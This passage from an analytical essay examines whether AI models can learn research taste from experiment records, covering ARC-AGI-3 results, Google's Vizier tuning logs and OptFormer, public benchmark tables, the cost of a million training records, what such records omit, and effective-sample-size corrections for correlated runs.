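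The score depends on how much experience a player needs. For each level, the scorers divide a good human player's number of actions by the model's and square the result. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking does not lower the score. The foundation says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. An ordinary player would score well below 100%.

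Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes back its action. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI's preferred setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games in the table unpublished, and they are harder than the public ones.

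| Model | Games | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the benchmark's release in March 2026 | Semi-private | Official setup, no added tools | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | Official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's setup, with reasoning kept and history condensed | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard harness | 62.7% |
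| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Provider Adapter, with reasoning kept and history condensed | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a very large rise. Many reports instead compare the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

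Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's games, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a meaningful step change, including in how efficiently the model learns. By this measure, a machine now learns from less experience than a typical person on tasks designed around human priors.

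The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. For research taste, this spending on thinking may be worthwhile, since large experiments can cost far more than the thinking that precedes them.

OpenAI found that when the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, the model could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history nearly tripled its score. Even in a game with simple rules, the model learned much less from a list of actions and results than from the same list with its reasoning attached.

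The result may not carry over directly to research, for two reasons. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas machine learning experiments are noisy and a project often has no agreed measure of success. The efficiency may also depend on extensive earlier practice. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could train a model on large numbers of similar games, and its designers believe something similar happened with earlier ARC puzzles, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. Such practice does give a model a prior, but building one for research would take many practice projects, which cost far more than practice games.

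### Whether human priors fit neural networks

The priors in these studies are about objects, falling and things with intentions. Nothing in infancy prepares anyone to guess how a neural network's millions or billions of weights will respond to a new optimizer. This fits Sourbut's view that nobody is born with taste in a new field, though he thinks broad habits of exploration, such as open-mindedness and seeking novelty, carry over.

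If so, people lose much of their head start when they move from video games to machine learning. An experienced researcher relies mostly on learned knowledge: some mathematics, a sense of what past papers found, and the lessons of their own runs. Models have read most of the published part of this knowledge, which may be why Claude Opus 5 could forecast the failure of the Muon variant so closely without seeing any records. People still have an advantage in knowledge that nobody has written down.

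Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He allowed that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He therefore suspected that people simply have a better way of learning. That would give them an advantage in any field, including research on neural networks.

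Sutskever's argument is hard to test, because a student of programming already has language, logic and years of schooling, all of which may help. It also predates the ARC-AGI-3 results, which show that a model can be efficient in at least one kind of unfamiliar task. Those results don't show whether the model has a better way of learning or a better prior. The difference matters for choosing experiments, because a better way of learning would still work in a field where little is known, which is where a prior from text would be weakest.

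By the earlier count, the machine's lead was 960 to one over the projects a person leads, and 175 to one over those a person leads or watches. Any human advantage in learning reduces that lead. If people learn 100 times as much from each project, it shrinks to 9.6 or 1.75 to one. If they learn 1,000 times as much, the person is ahead on either count. DDQN learned more than 1,000 times less efficiently than people on half of the 90 games, while Astra learned at least as efficiently as people on its own games. But both learned from games that gave immediate feedback on every move, and a research project may take two years to provide feedback.

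## What records of experiments exist and what they leave out

Google alone holds more than 100 billion experiment records, if settings and a score are enough to count as a record. They come from Vizier, a service that people at Google use to tune machine-learning models and other systems. A team lists the settings it can vary, such as the learning rate, and Vizier proposes values, receives the result, then proposes new values. Each round is a trial, and a series of trials on one problem is a study. *OmniPred* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held more than 70 million studies and 120 billion trials from about 14,000 users as of March 2023. The paper gives these figures only as orders of magnitude, because there are many ways to decide what counts as a legitimate trial.

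Much of this has little to do with research. Some studies tune a simulator of advertising bids, and some of the heaviest users are automated programs that test software. Song and colleagues discarded the heaviest users' studies so that they would not dominate the data. The group they describe that comes closest to research on AI training is a set of deep-learning experiments on optimizers and tuning, with about 2,000 studies averaging 176 trials each, or some 350,000 trials in all.

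A well-labelled study might have the title "convnet on cifar10", meaning an image-recognition network trained on a standard collection of small photographs. It would list the allowed learning rates and optimizers, and the accuracy each combination reached. Many real studies include less information. In the samples that Song and colleagues print, titles are often strings of random characters and descriptions are blank. In one protein-design study, the parameters are numbered from p00000000 upwards and the objective has no name. Meaningful labels help a model predict results. When Song and colleagues replaced the names in one large group of studies with meaningless codes, their model's average error rose from 15% to 43% of the range of results in a study.

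### What a model learned from tuning logs

*Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes how an earlier team at Google trained a model called OptFormer on part of the same database. The team used about 750,000 Vizier studies averaging 300 trials each, or roughly 225 million trials. They added 20 million studies generated by running seven search algorithms on public benchmarks and artificial functions. They wrote out each study as text, with its description followed by its trials in order, and rounded each number to one of 1,000 levels. OptFormer, a fairly small language model with 250 million parameters, then learned to predict the next item in the text, which could be the setting the original search tried next or the result it got.

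A model that learns to predict the next setting is learning to imitate. When Chen and colleagues gave OptFormer the name of a search algorithm, it closely reproduced that algorithm's choices. But even a perfect copy can't do better than the original, and OptFormer's imitation of Vizier's algorithm did somewhat worse than Vizier.

OptFormer could do better by predicting results. Chen and colleagues had it generate 100 candidate settings, forecast the result of each, and try the one with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. This version beat every other method they tested, on 16 problems built from Vizier data and 86 from a public benchmark. The problems were statistical models fitted to past trials, so the test involved no new training runs of the original systems. Still, OptFormer had learned from the logs to do something that the searches recorded in them did not,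 and it could learn this only because each record included an outcome.

In every Vizier study, someone had already decided which settings to vary and what to measure. OptFormer learned to choose values within those limits. Its training data contained no examples of a researcher deciding that the learning rate was not worth tuning, or that the project was a mistake.

### Public tables and open projects

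Outsiders can't use Vizier's private logs, and Song and colleagues also withheld their trained models in case someone used them to reconstruct the data. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2026) describes BBO-Pile, which is the largest public substitute by its makers' account. They ran six search algorithms 30 times on each of 3,095 problems, which produced 557,100 searches of 100 trials each. Hardly any of these roughly 56 million trials required a new experiment, because the results came from existing tables, estimates based on the nearest tested settings, or artificial functions. The whole job took about 50,600 hours on ordinary processors, or around three seconds per trial.

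Some of the tables come from researchers who trained every option in advance. NAS-Bench-101 covers 423,624 designs for a small image-recognition network. Its makers trained each design for four lengths of time and evaluated it three times at each, producing over five million trained models, according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). A later table, NAS-Bench-201, covers 15,625 designs on three collections of images. Because these tables are complete, they include results for designs that any sensible researcher would have rejected, which very few other records do.

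These records can be complete only because they cover a narrow range of designs. The designs in NAS-Bench-101 differ in how up to seven nodes connect and in which of three operations each node performs. NAS-Bench-301 covers more than 10^21 designs, but it was built from results for only about 60,000 and uses statistical models to estimate the rest, as *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (2022) explains.

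OpenML, a public website, holds millions of runs that its users have uploaded. Each run includes the data, the algorithm and its settings, the model's predictions and various scores (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, *OpenML*, 2025). Fixed rules for splitting the data make runs by different people comparable. Most of the datasets are tables of rows and columns, from fields such as healthcare and finance, so an AI could learn little from them about training language models. Contributors run the experiments on their own computers and decide whether to upload the results.

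Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, builds language models in public and keeps records that are closer to a research diary. Its contributors describe each experiment in a public post before running it, then link the code, the training logs and their conclusions, even when the idea fails. Readers can see what the contributors hoped to learn before they knew the result. But Marin is a single project, and it has recorded far fewer experiments than a commercial tuning log.

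### Agents and laboratories

Research agents, AI systems that propose, code and run experiments, leave records as a by-product. The second version of the AI Scientist, released in 2025, uses tree search, trying several variations of an attempt and continuing from the promising ones. If the user saves the tree, it shows the failed branches and the order in which the agent tried them. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026) has an agent edit a training program, train for five minutes and keep the change if the score improves. One processor can produce records of about 100 such experiments overnight. However, a saved tree includes only the ideas the agent proposed, so a model trained on it would share any blind spots in the agent's taste.

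AI laboratories hold the records most relevant to decisions about how to train the largest models, but have published little about them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once. Any estimate of how many experiments they run is a guess, but if each ran one a week, they would produce a million records in about 33 weeks. At the average processor time per experiment that Wang and colleagues measured, this would keep about 11,600 processors running continuously. Wang and colleagues warn that better prediction could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives.

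### What a million records cost

Wang and colleagues used 171,862 hours on H100 processors to produce their 2,653 records, an average of about 65 hours each. The average varied by type of experiment, from 16 hours for speeding up a finished model to 407 for reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Within pretraining, it ranged from 18 to 117 hours. They value an H100 hour at $3.

Some experiments are cheaper. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives the training time for one NAS-Bench-101 network as about 0.7 hours on the processors of the time. The table applies the $3 price to a million records of each kind.

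| Kind of experiment | GPU-hours per record | Cost of a million | Time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute training run (Autoresearch) | 0.08 | $250,000 | 50 minutes |
| Small image network (NAS-Bench-101) | 0.7 | $2.1 million | 7 hours |
| Running a finished model faster | 16 | $48 million | 7 days |
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model (OLMo3) | 18 | $54 million | 7 days |
| Average record of Wang and colleagues | 65 | $194 million | 27 days |
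| Reinforcement learning on code, 7-billion-parameter model | 407 | $1.2 billion | 170 days |

A large technology company could afford any of these, so cost alone does not refute the claim that a machine can be given a million outcomes (premise 3). A company that already runs many experiments could also collect records for little more than the cost of logging them.

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, needs about 100 times the compute. Producing a million pretraining records from models of a billion parameters, which is still small for a language model, would therefore take about 1.8 billion GPU-hours, or two years on 100,000 GPUs.

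Counting projects instead of runs also increases the compute needed. A million project outcomes would take about 1.7 billion GPU-hours, or nearly two years on the same machines, assuming 26 runs per project and the average GPU time per run. Someone would also have to think of a million projects and decide whether each had been worthwhile.

### What the records leave out

The records of Wang and colleagues include the setting, the change, the result, the random seed and whether the run finished, but they have no field for why anyone launched the run. Vizier's logs have a similar gap. Chen and colleagues often couldn't tell which search algorithm had proposed a setting, let alone what the team wanted to find out.

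The reason for a run can change what its score means. Suppose two runs get the same terrible score. In one, a researcher hoped a new optimizer would work. In the other, a researcher corrupted the training data to check that the evaluation would detect the damage, and it did. The second experiment succeeded, but a learner given only the changes and scores would treat both as bad choices.

Rejected options are usually missing too, and even a list of them would not show how they would have turned out. *AI needs science's search history*, a 2026 essay in the investment firm newsletter Air Street Press, gives the example of a laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one. Outcomes exist only for the experiment the laboratory chose, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A model trained on such records can learn to imitate the laboratory's taste, but the records can't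 show whether that taste was good. The model may also learn false general lessons from local circumstances. If a laboratory never used a certain kind of microscope because it did not own one, the model may learn that the microscope is rarely worth using.

Automatic logs are more likely than papers to include failures, but people often remove the failures before training a model. Song and colleagues dropped trials that ran out of memory or produced invalid numbers, so their model couldn't learn from those trials that some settings crash a run, which is among the most useful things a beginner learns.

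Attempts to preserve negative results in the scientific literature have had little success. The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* published around 200 papers between 2002 and 2017, according to Air Street Press. Its first paper examined 234 studies with negative results in leading medical journals and found that only 30% discussed statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small to test it.

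Yet failures can be valuable when someone keeps them in a usable form. Chemists at Haverford College compiled nearly 4,000 reactions that one laboratory had performed over a decade, many of them unreported failures. They described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a model to predict which new combinations would form crystals. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that the model's recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, against 78% for the researchers' own. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the failures. But a model trained on nearly 4,000 outcomes beat experienced chemists at a narrow task, which suggests that a machine may need far fewer than a million.

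Finally, the records leave out whether a whole research direction turned out to be worthwhile. The record of an optimizer comparison ends with the score. Two years later, the optimizer may be part of every large training run or may have proved unstable at scale, and nobody adds this to the original record. A company could recover some of this information by checking which changes remain in its current training code. But a change may have survived because an influential person liked it, or disappeared because the product it served was cancelled.

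### Knowledge that nobody writes down

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built one and published a description, but Collins found that no group succeeded by using written sources alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who had built a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had not built one was not enough, and even long contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

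This was partly because some scientists kept details from their rivals. But builders also knew things they could not have written down, because they did not realise those things mattered. For instance, one of the laser's electrical leads had to be short, and some people got this right by copying a working layout before anyone understood why. Collins's work helped make tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person can't fully put into words, a standard topic in the study of science.

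This problem is smaller for machine-learning experiments than for lasers, because the apparatus is code. Another team can often repeat a run from the saved code, data and random seed without meeting whoever wrote it. The reasons for choosing a run are harder to capture. A researcher who abandons a run because the error curve "looks wrong", or who distrusts a gain because it came too easily, may be unable to explain the judgement, and the log of an abandoned run records only that it stopped.

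Records can sometimes reveal what the experimenters missed. When the Haverford team turned their model into a flowchart, they found that polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's charge, mattered in a way their years of lab work had not led them to expect. Records could also have revealed the importance of the length of the laser's lead, but only if somebody had recorded it for both working and failed devices. A learner with many records can discover an unnoticed cause if the records include that cause or something closely related to it. In machine learning, a complete copy of the code and training logs captures many quantities that might matter with almost no effort, which is an advantage over most laboratory sciences, but it leaves out the conversation in which the team decided what to try.

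### Logging research as it happens

Some scientists have begun to record those conversations. Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge, described his group's system at a 2026 conference. It saves spoken and written discussions and maps the ideas in them as a branching diagram. An idea splits when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, merges with another when separate evidence points the same way, and goes dark when people stop pursuing it. One AI agent scores the novelty of ideas, and another is meant to learn how the scientists reason.

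Air Street Press argues that a useful record of a decision should contain the evidence available at the time and all the options, with a forecast, a confidence level and a cost for each. It should also state the choice and the reason for it, then the result and how it changed the scientist's mind. The forecasts must be saved before the result is known, so that nobody can adjust them in hindsight. Such a record would fill most of the gaps in a tuning log. But it takes effort to keep, and scientists who know that someone will score their decisions may write whatever looks good.

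Rejected options would still lack outcomes, so Air Street Press suggests that laboratories sometimes pay to run their second choice. This can take weeks in biology. In machine learning, it would cost about $194 per decision, based on the average cost of Wang and colleagues' records, or about $19 million for 100,000 out of a million decisions. It would help most to select the rejected options at random, because researchers who picked them by hand would again leave out the ideas they habitually overlook.

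AI companies already have some records of this kind, because their researchers increasingly work through tools that save the discussion, code and results together. Anthropic took 129 decision points from real sessions with its coding assistant between January and March 2026, showed models the work up to the point where a person took a detour, and asked what to do next. Air Street Press reports that Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic had picked moments when the person could have done better. In another 127 cases, where the person's choice was already strong, the models improved on it only about 20% of the time.

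No one has tested whether such histories teach taste in general or only the habits of one laboratory. Air Street Press proposes giving one model published papers and another the same papers plus decision histories, then asking both to rank experiments in unfamiliar laboratories before anyone knows the results. If the histories helped only in the laboratory that produced them, they would be a good institutional memory. If they also helped elsewhere, they would have captured some of what Collins's laser builders could pass on only in person.

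## How many independent lessons a million records hold

A hyperparameter sweep trains the same model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Suppose a laboratory tries a new optimizer on a small model with 500 combinations of settings. If the optimizer works poorly on that model, nearly all 500 scores will be poor for the same reason. The laboratory's log grows by 500 records, but for someone estimating how often new optimizers help, the last 400 add little to the first 100.

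The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Survey researchers needed such a measure because people in the same neighbourhood tend to resemble one another. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the formula for groups of equal size in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of records and m is the number in each group, so m is 500 if each group is one sweep. The correlation within a group, ρ, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between groups. Suppose the average gain varies from sweep to sweep with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits per byte, and runs within a sweep vary with the same standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so ρ is 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.5. If the standard deviation within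 a sweep were 0.04 instead, ρ would be 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.04²), or 0.2.

The formula comes from the variance of an average over the records, such as the average gain from a new optimizer. If each record has variance σ², the sum of the m records in one sweep has a variance equal to m variances of σ² plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², or mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Different sweeps are independent, so their variances add, and the average of all n records has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of an average of n_eff independent records, gives the formula. Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect.

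According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), test questions that share a reading passage count as a single observation if their scores are perfectly correlated, and as separate observations if their scores are uncorrelated.

### A million runs in 2,000 sweeps

If a million runs consist of 2,000 sweeps of 500 runs each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 250.5, so the million runs are equivalent to about 3,990 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 9,920, which is close to the one in a hundred used in the opening calculation.

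Longer sweeps would hardly help. With k sweeps of m runs each, the effective sample size is km / (1 − ρ + mρ), which approaches k/ρ from below as m grows. So 2,000 sweeps of any length are equivalent to fewer than 4,000 independent runs at ρ = 0.5, or fewer than 10,000 at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0.5, ten runs per sweep give an effective sample size of about 3,640, and the other 980,000 runs add less than 400 to it.

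Some real archives are about as repetitive as this invented one. Song and colleagues described about 2,000 deep-learning studies in Google's tuning logs, averaging 176 trials each. At an assumed ρ of 0.5, those roughly 350,000 trials equal about 3,980 independent ones, almost as many as the invented million records do. But at the same ρ, the 750,000 studies used to train OptFormer would equal about 1.5 million independent trials, because there are so many more studies.

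The assumed values of ρ may be too high. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most measured values lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide. If ρ were 0.05, the million runs would equal about 38,500 independent runs. But runs in a sweep share code, data and a model, which probably makes them more alike than students who share a seminar. A laboratory could estimate ρ from its own logs.

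### The same correction for a person

A person's projects also resemble one another. Suppose the 30 projects in the popular contrast fall into three lines of work with ten projects each, and ρ is again 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 30 projects provide about as much information as 5.5 independent ones.

| Assumed correlation within groups | Machine: a million runs | Person: 30 projects | Ratio |
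|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw count) | 1,000,000 | 30 | 33,000 to 1 |
| ρ = 0.2 for both | 9,920 | 10.7 | 930 to 1 |
| ρ = 0.5 for both | 3,990 | 5.5 | 730 to 1 |

The correction removes at least 97% of the machine's lead, and the value of ρ makes little difference as long as it is the same for the machine and the person. When groups are large, the lead approaches the ratio of group counts, which is 2,000 sweeps to three lines of work, or 667 to one. If ρ were 0.5 for the machine and 0.2 for the person, the lead would fall to about 370 to one.

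Having only three groups also makes it hard to tell how much groups differ. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated collections of texts in which each person had written several. The margins of error were accurate only when they reflected both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which for the average of equal groups is the number of groups minus one. With three groups, a 95% margin of error is 4.3 standard errors on each side, compared with about 1.96 for 2,000 groups. A researcher who has worked in three areas therefore has a poor basis for judging how a fourth will turn out, much worse than that of a machine with 2,000 varied sweeps.

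### What the same sweep can and can't answer

The figure of 3,990 applies to questions about an average across sweeps. For other questions, the same records hold more or fewer independent lessons. To find out which learning rate works best, a researcher compares runs within one sweep. Anything those runs share, such as an optimizer poorly suited to the model, cancels out. The difference between two runs from the same sweep has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), against 2σ² for two runs from different sweeps. At ρ = 0.5 that halves the variance, so one comparison within a sweep gives as much information as two between sweeps. Correlation helps here, and a sweep of 500 runs can hold hundreds of lessons about learning rates.

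*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, had to allow for both effects of grouping. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Grouping reduced the precision of comparisons between prompts, with a design effect of 3.83 in one case, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.15. Comparisons between models became more precise because every model had answered the same prompts.

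The sweep of 500 runs gives perhaps one answer about whether the new optimizer was worth trying, which comes from comparing its best score with the old optimizer's best score after equal tuning. If the code contains a mistake, all 500 runs contain it, and the extra runs only make a wrong answer look more certain. A million runs, divided into sweeps of this size, provide at most 2,000 such answers. That is about 67 times the 30 projects, before correcting for similar methods among the sweeps or similarities among the projects.

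Research taste requires learning both which settings work and which methods are worth a sweep at all. Lessons about settings are mainly what a tuning program needs, while a researcher with fifty ideas and enough compute for six mainly needs to know which methods to sweep.

### Runs within sweeps within architectures

Sweeps can also resemble each other. Several may use the same architecture (the design of the network), and a laboratory's sweeps share its code, its data and its habits. The design effect extends to such nested groups. Let a, s and r be the shares of variance that come from differences between architectures, between sweeps on the same architecture, and between runs in the same sweep. With A architectures, S sweeps and n runs, spread evenly,

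n_eff = 1 / (a/A + s/S + r/n)

Suppose the 2,000 sweeps cover 20 architectures, and that differences between architectures account for 0.1 of the variance, differences between sweeps for 0.4, and differences between runs for 0.5. Two runs in the same sweep still have a correlation of 0.5, but the million runs now equal about 192 independent ones, down from 3,990. Adding runs and sweeps on the same architectures could not take the total past 200, the number of architectures divided by their share of the variance. If each of the person's three lines of work used a different architecture, their 30 projects would still equal 5.5 independent ones, and the ratio would be 35 to one. The person would remain behind if they learned ten times as much from each independent outcome, but would be ahead if they learned 100 times as much.

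If all the sweeps came from one laboratory, and differences between laboratories accounted for an assumed tenth of the variance, the records could never count as more than ten independent ones for predicting results at laboratories in general. This limit doesn't apply to a company that only wants to predict results in its own code. The limit for architectures may still apply, because next year's model may use one that isn't in the log.

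Wang and colleagues' data are also nested. Their records come from only nine settings, five of which are broadly similar small language models. To calculate margins of error for forecasts across settings, they resampled groups of similar changes but kept the settings fixed. The margins therefore reflect how the results might vary with other changes in the same settings, but not how they might vary in a new setting.

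### Random seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually get slightly different scores, because the seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Wang and colleagues ran the unchanged training recipe with three seeds in each of five small language-model settings. The scores' standard deviations ranged from 0.0034 to 0.0057 bits per byte.

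Detecting small improvements therefore takes many runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.005 and a change improves the score by 0.02. One run with the change and one without would usually be enough to detect it. If the improvement were 0.002, the researcher would need about 98 runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Those 196 records would provide one lesson, that the change helps slightly.

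Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated comparisons between methods that were each run once, using variation taken from five real deep-learning tasks. The comparisons showed an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none, and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. An archive of single-run comparisons would contain many such errors.

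A random seed can affect both a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, but the effects of these on the result overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeatedly trained a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each case used only five models, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same kind of overlap in image generators. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), any one source of randomness produced the full variation once training was long enough.

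Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating a run with only new initial weights is not enough to measure the uncertainty in how well a method performs in general. Such repeats all use the same split between training and test data, and the same tuned settings. Up to 100 of them were worth at most about two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning. A ceiling of two corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. Unlike the value assumed in the sweep example, this one is based on measurements, though it describes repeats of one method and not the gains from different methods.

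### Near-duplicates

Two runs can have different settings and still be near-copies, because some settings hardly matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a review, explains that a few settings often account for most of the variation in results. Suppose a team tries every combination of ten learning rates and ten values of a setting that has no effect. Its 100 runs test only ten learning rates, ten times each. If the team had picked all the values at random, the same number of runs would have tested 100 learning rates.

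Public datasets contain larger blocks of repeated material. The trials in BBO-Pile cover only 3,095 problems. For learning lessons that should carry over to new problems, they are equivalent to at most 6,190 independent trials, assuming ρ is 0.5. The trained networks in NAS-Bench-101 all classify the same photographs, so they can show in great detail which designs work on those photographs but provide hardly any evidence about whether those designs work on other data.

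Near-duplicates also inflate test scores, since a model can do well by copying the result of an almost identical run. When Wang and colleagues tested forecasts across settings, they therefore excluded from the supplied records every change that closely resembled one in the test. The 71 test changes fell into 69 groups of similar changes, so the test set itself contained little repetition.

### Measured redundancy

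The results of a sweep can follow a simple pattern. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three scenarios. Among the best 34% to 57% of runs, depending on the scenario, the score behaved like a quadratic function of the settings plus random noise. In one scenario, they tuned six settings of a small language model. A quadratic function of six variables has 28 coefficients, so these and the size of the noise would describe how the score varied across the better runs in that scenario.

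Lourie and colleagues could describe the distribution of good scores with four numbers: the best achievable average score, the amount of noise, the effective number of settings and a measure of how common good scores are. From 48 runs, they could estimate how a longer search would progress. The remaining 976 runs would mainly make such estimates more precise. But the pattern doesn't hold for bad settings, where training may become unstable, and a learner might find out from those records what to avoid.

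Other researchers have looked for redundancy in the benchmark scores of finished models, using factor or principal-component analysis to find a few underlying quantities that could account for many scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), three components explained about 97% of the variation. The largest was general capability, and the other two related to reasoning and programming. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also found a few factors behind the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a single component explained 95% of the variation among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks.

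The largest of these collections covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks but has only 23% of the possible scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. They had first merged different versions of the same model or benchmark, because near-copies would have added redundancy. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted the rest with a median error of 3.93 points.

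In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) measured how many independent directions a set of scores contains. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the share of the variance explained by component i. It equals 6 if six components explain equal shares, and 1 if one component explains all the variance. On a leaderboard of six benchmarks, the first component explained 75.6% of the variance, and the effective dimensionality was 1.7. For the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified it was 7.9, compared with about 106 if the results had been unrelated. Sha and Zhao treat these figures as upper limits, and estimate that correcting for the pass-or-fail scoring would roughly halve them.

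Adding more benchmarks to each experiment record therefore adds little information about how strong the resulting model is. The studies provide less evidence about how much experiments duplicate one another, because they compare models that differ so much in size and training that overall strength mostly determines the scores. A change to a training recipe might raise a model's mathematics score by one point and lower its programming score by one, and an error of nearly four points would hide both effects.

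Redundancy also depends on which models a study compares. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a multi-step reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models do better on both benchmarks. A researcher choosing between recipes for a model of fixed size needs to know how scores relate within such a narrow group, where scores that look interchangeable across all models may not be.

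### Spreading runs over more questions

A laboratory could increase the effective sample size without running more experiments by spreading its runs across more sweeps. At an assumed ρ of 0.5, a million runs divided into 100,000 sweeps of ten would be equivalent to about 182,000 independent runs, about 45 times as many as if they were divided into 2,000 sweeps of 500. Survey planners use the same reasoning. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* concludes that examining people in more places is more efficient than examining more people in each place, even though ρ in an earlier German survey was only between 0.005 and 0.036.

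Each new question takes work, because someone has to think of a method and write the code. If starting a sweep uses as much of a fixed budget as G runs, the sweep length that gives the largest effective sample size is √(G(1 − ρ)/ρ). At ρ = 0.5 and G = 100, the best length is ten. Sweeps of 500 would be best only if starting each one used as much of the budget as 250,000 runs. AI agents that can propose and code experiments with few resources lower G, which makes the best sweep length shorter. But the agents must propose methods that differ substantially, because 100,000 variations on the same few ideas would again form a few large groups.

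A laboratory can also vary more sources of randomness in each run without taking more time. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied the data split and every other source of randomness except the tuning, 100 runs took about 21 hours, the same as when they varied only the initial weights. Depending on the task, those 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 fully independent ones. Repeating the tuning for every run would have taken 1,070 hours.

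Correlation also shrinks if the learner can explain why groups differ. For example, two optimizer sweeps may differ partly because only one started from a recipe that already used Muon. Accounting for this leaves less unexplained variation between sweeps. If such facts explained half of the variation between sweeps, ρ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33. People can do this too, but a machine with 2,000 sweeps can test many more possible explanations.

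Long sweeps are still useful. Repeated runs measure the noise, and runs that vary two settings together reveal interactions, such as a high learning rate that helps only with large batches. Long sweeps also reduce the risk of rejecting a good method because it was poorly tuned. If a method works well at only a tenth of its settings, ten runs at random settings will miss all the good ones about 35% of the time, while 50 will miss them about 0.5% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, a million runs in sweeps of 50 would equal about 39,200 independent runs, nearly ten times as many as a million runs in sweeps of 500.

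## Models trained on published results

Results in conference papers cover far more questions than those in a tuning log, because almost every paper compares a new method with a different set of competing methods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such comparisons. Their hypothesis is close to Aschenbrenner's, except that the outcomes come from published papers.

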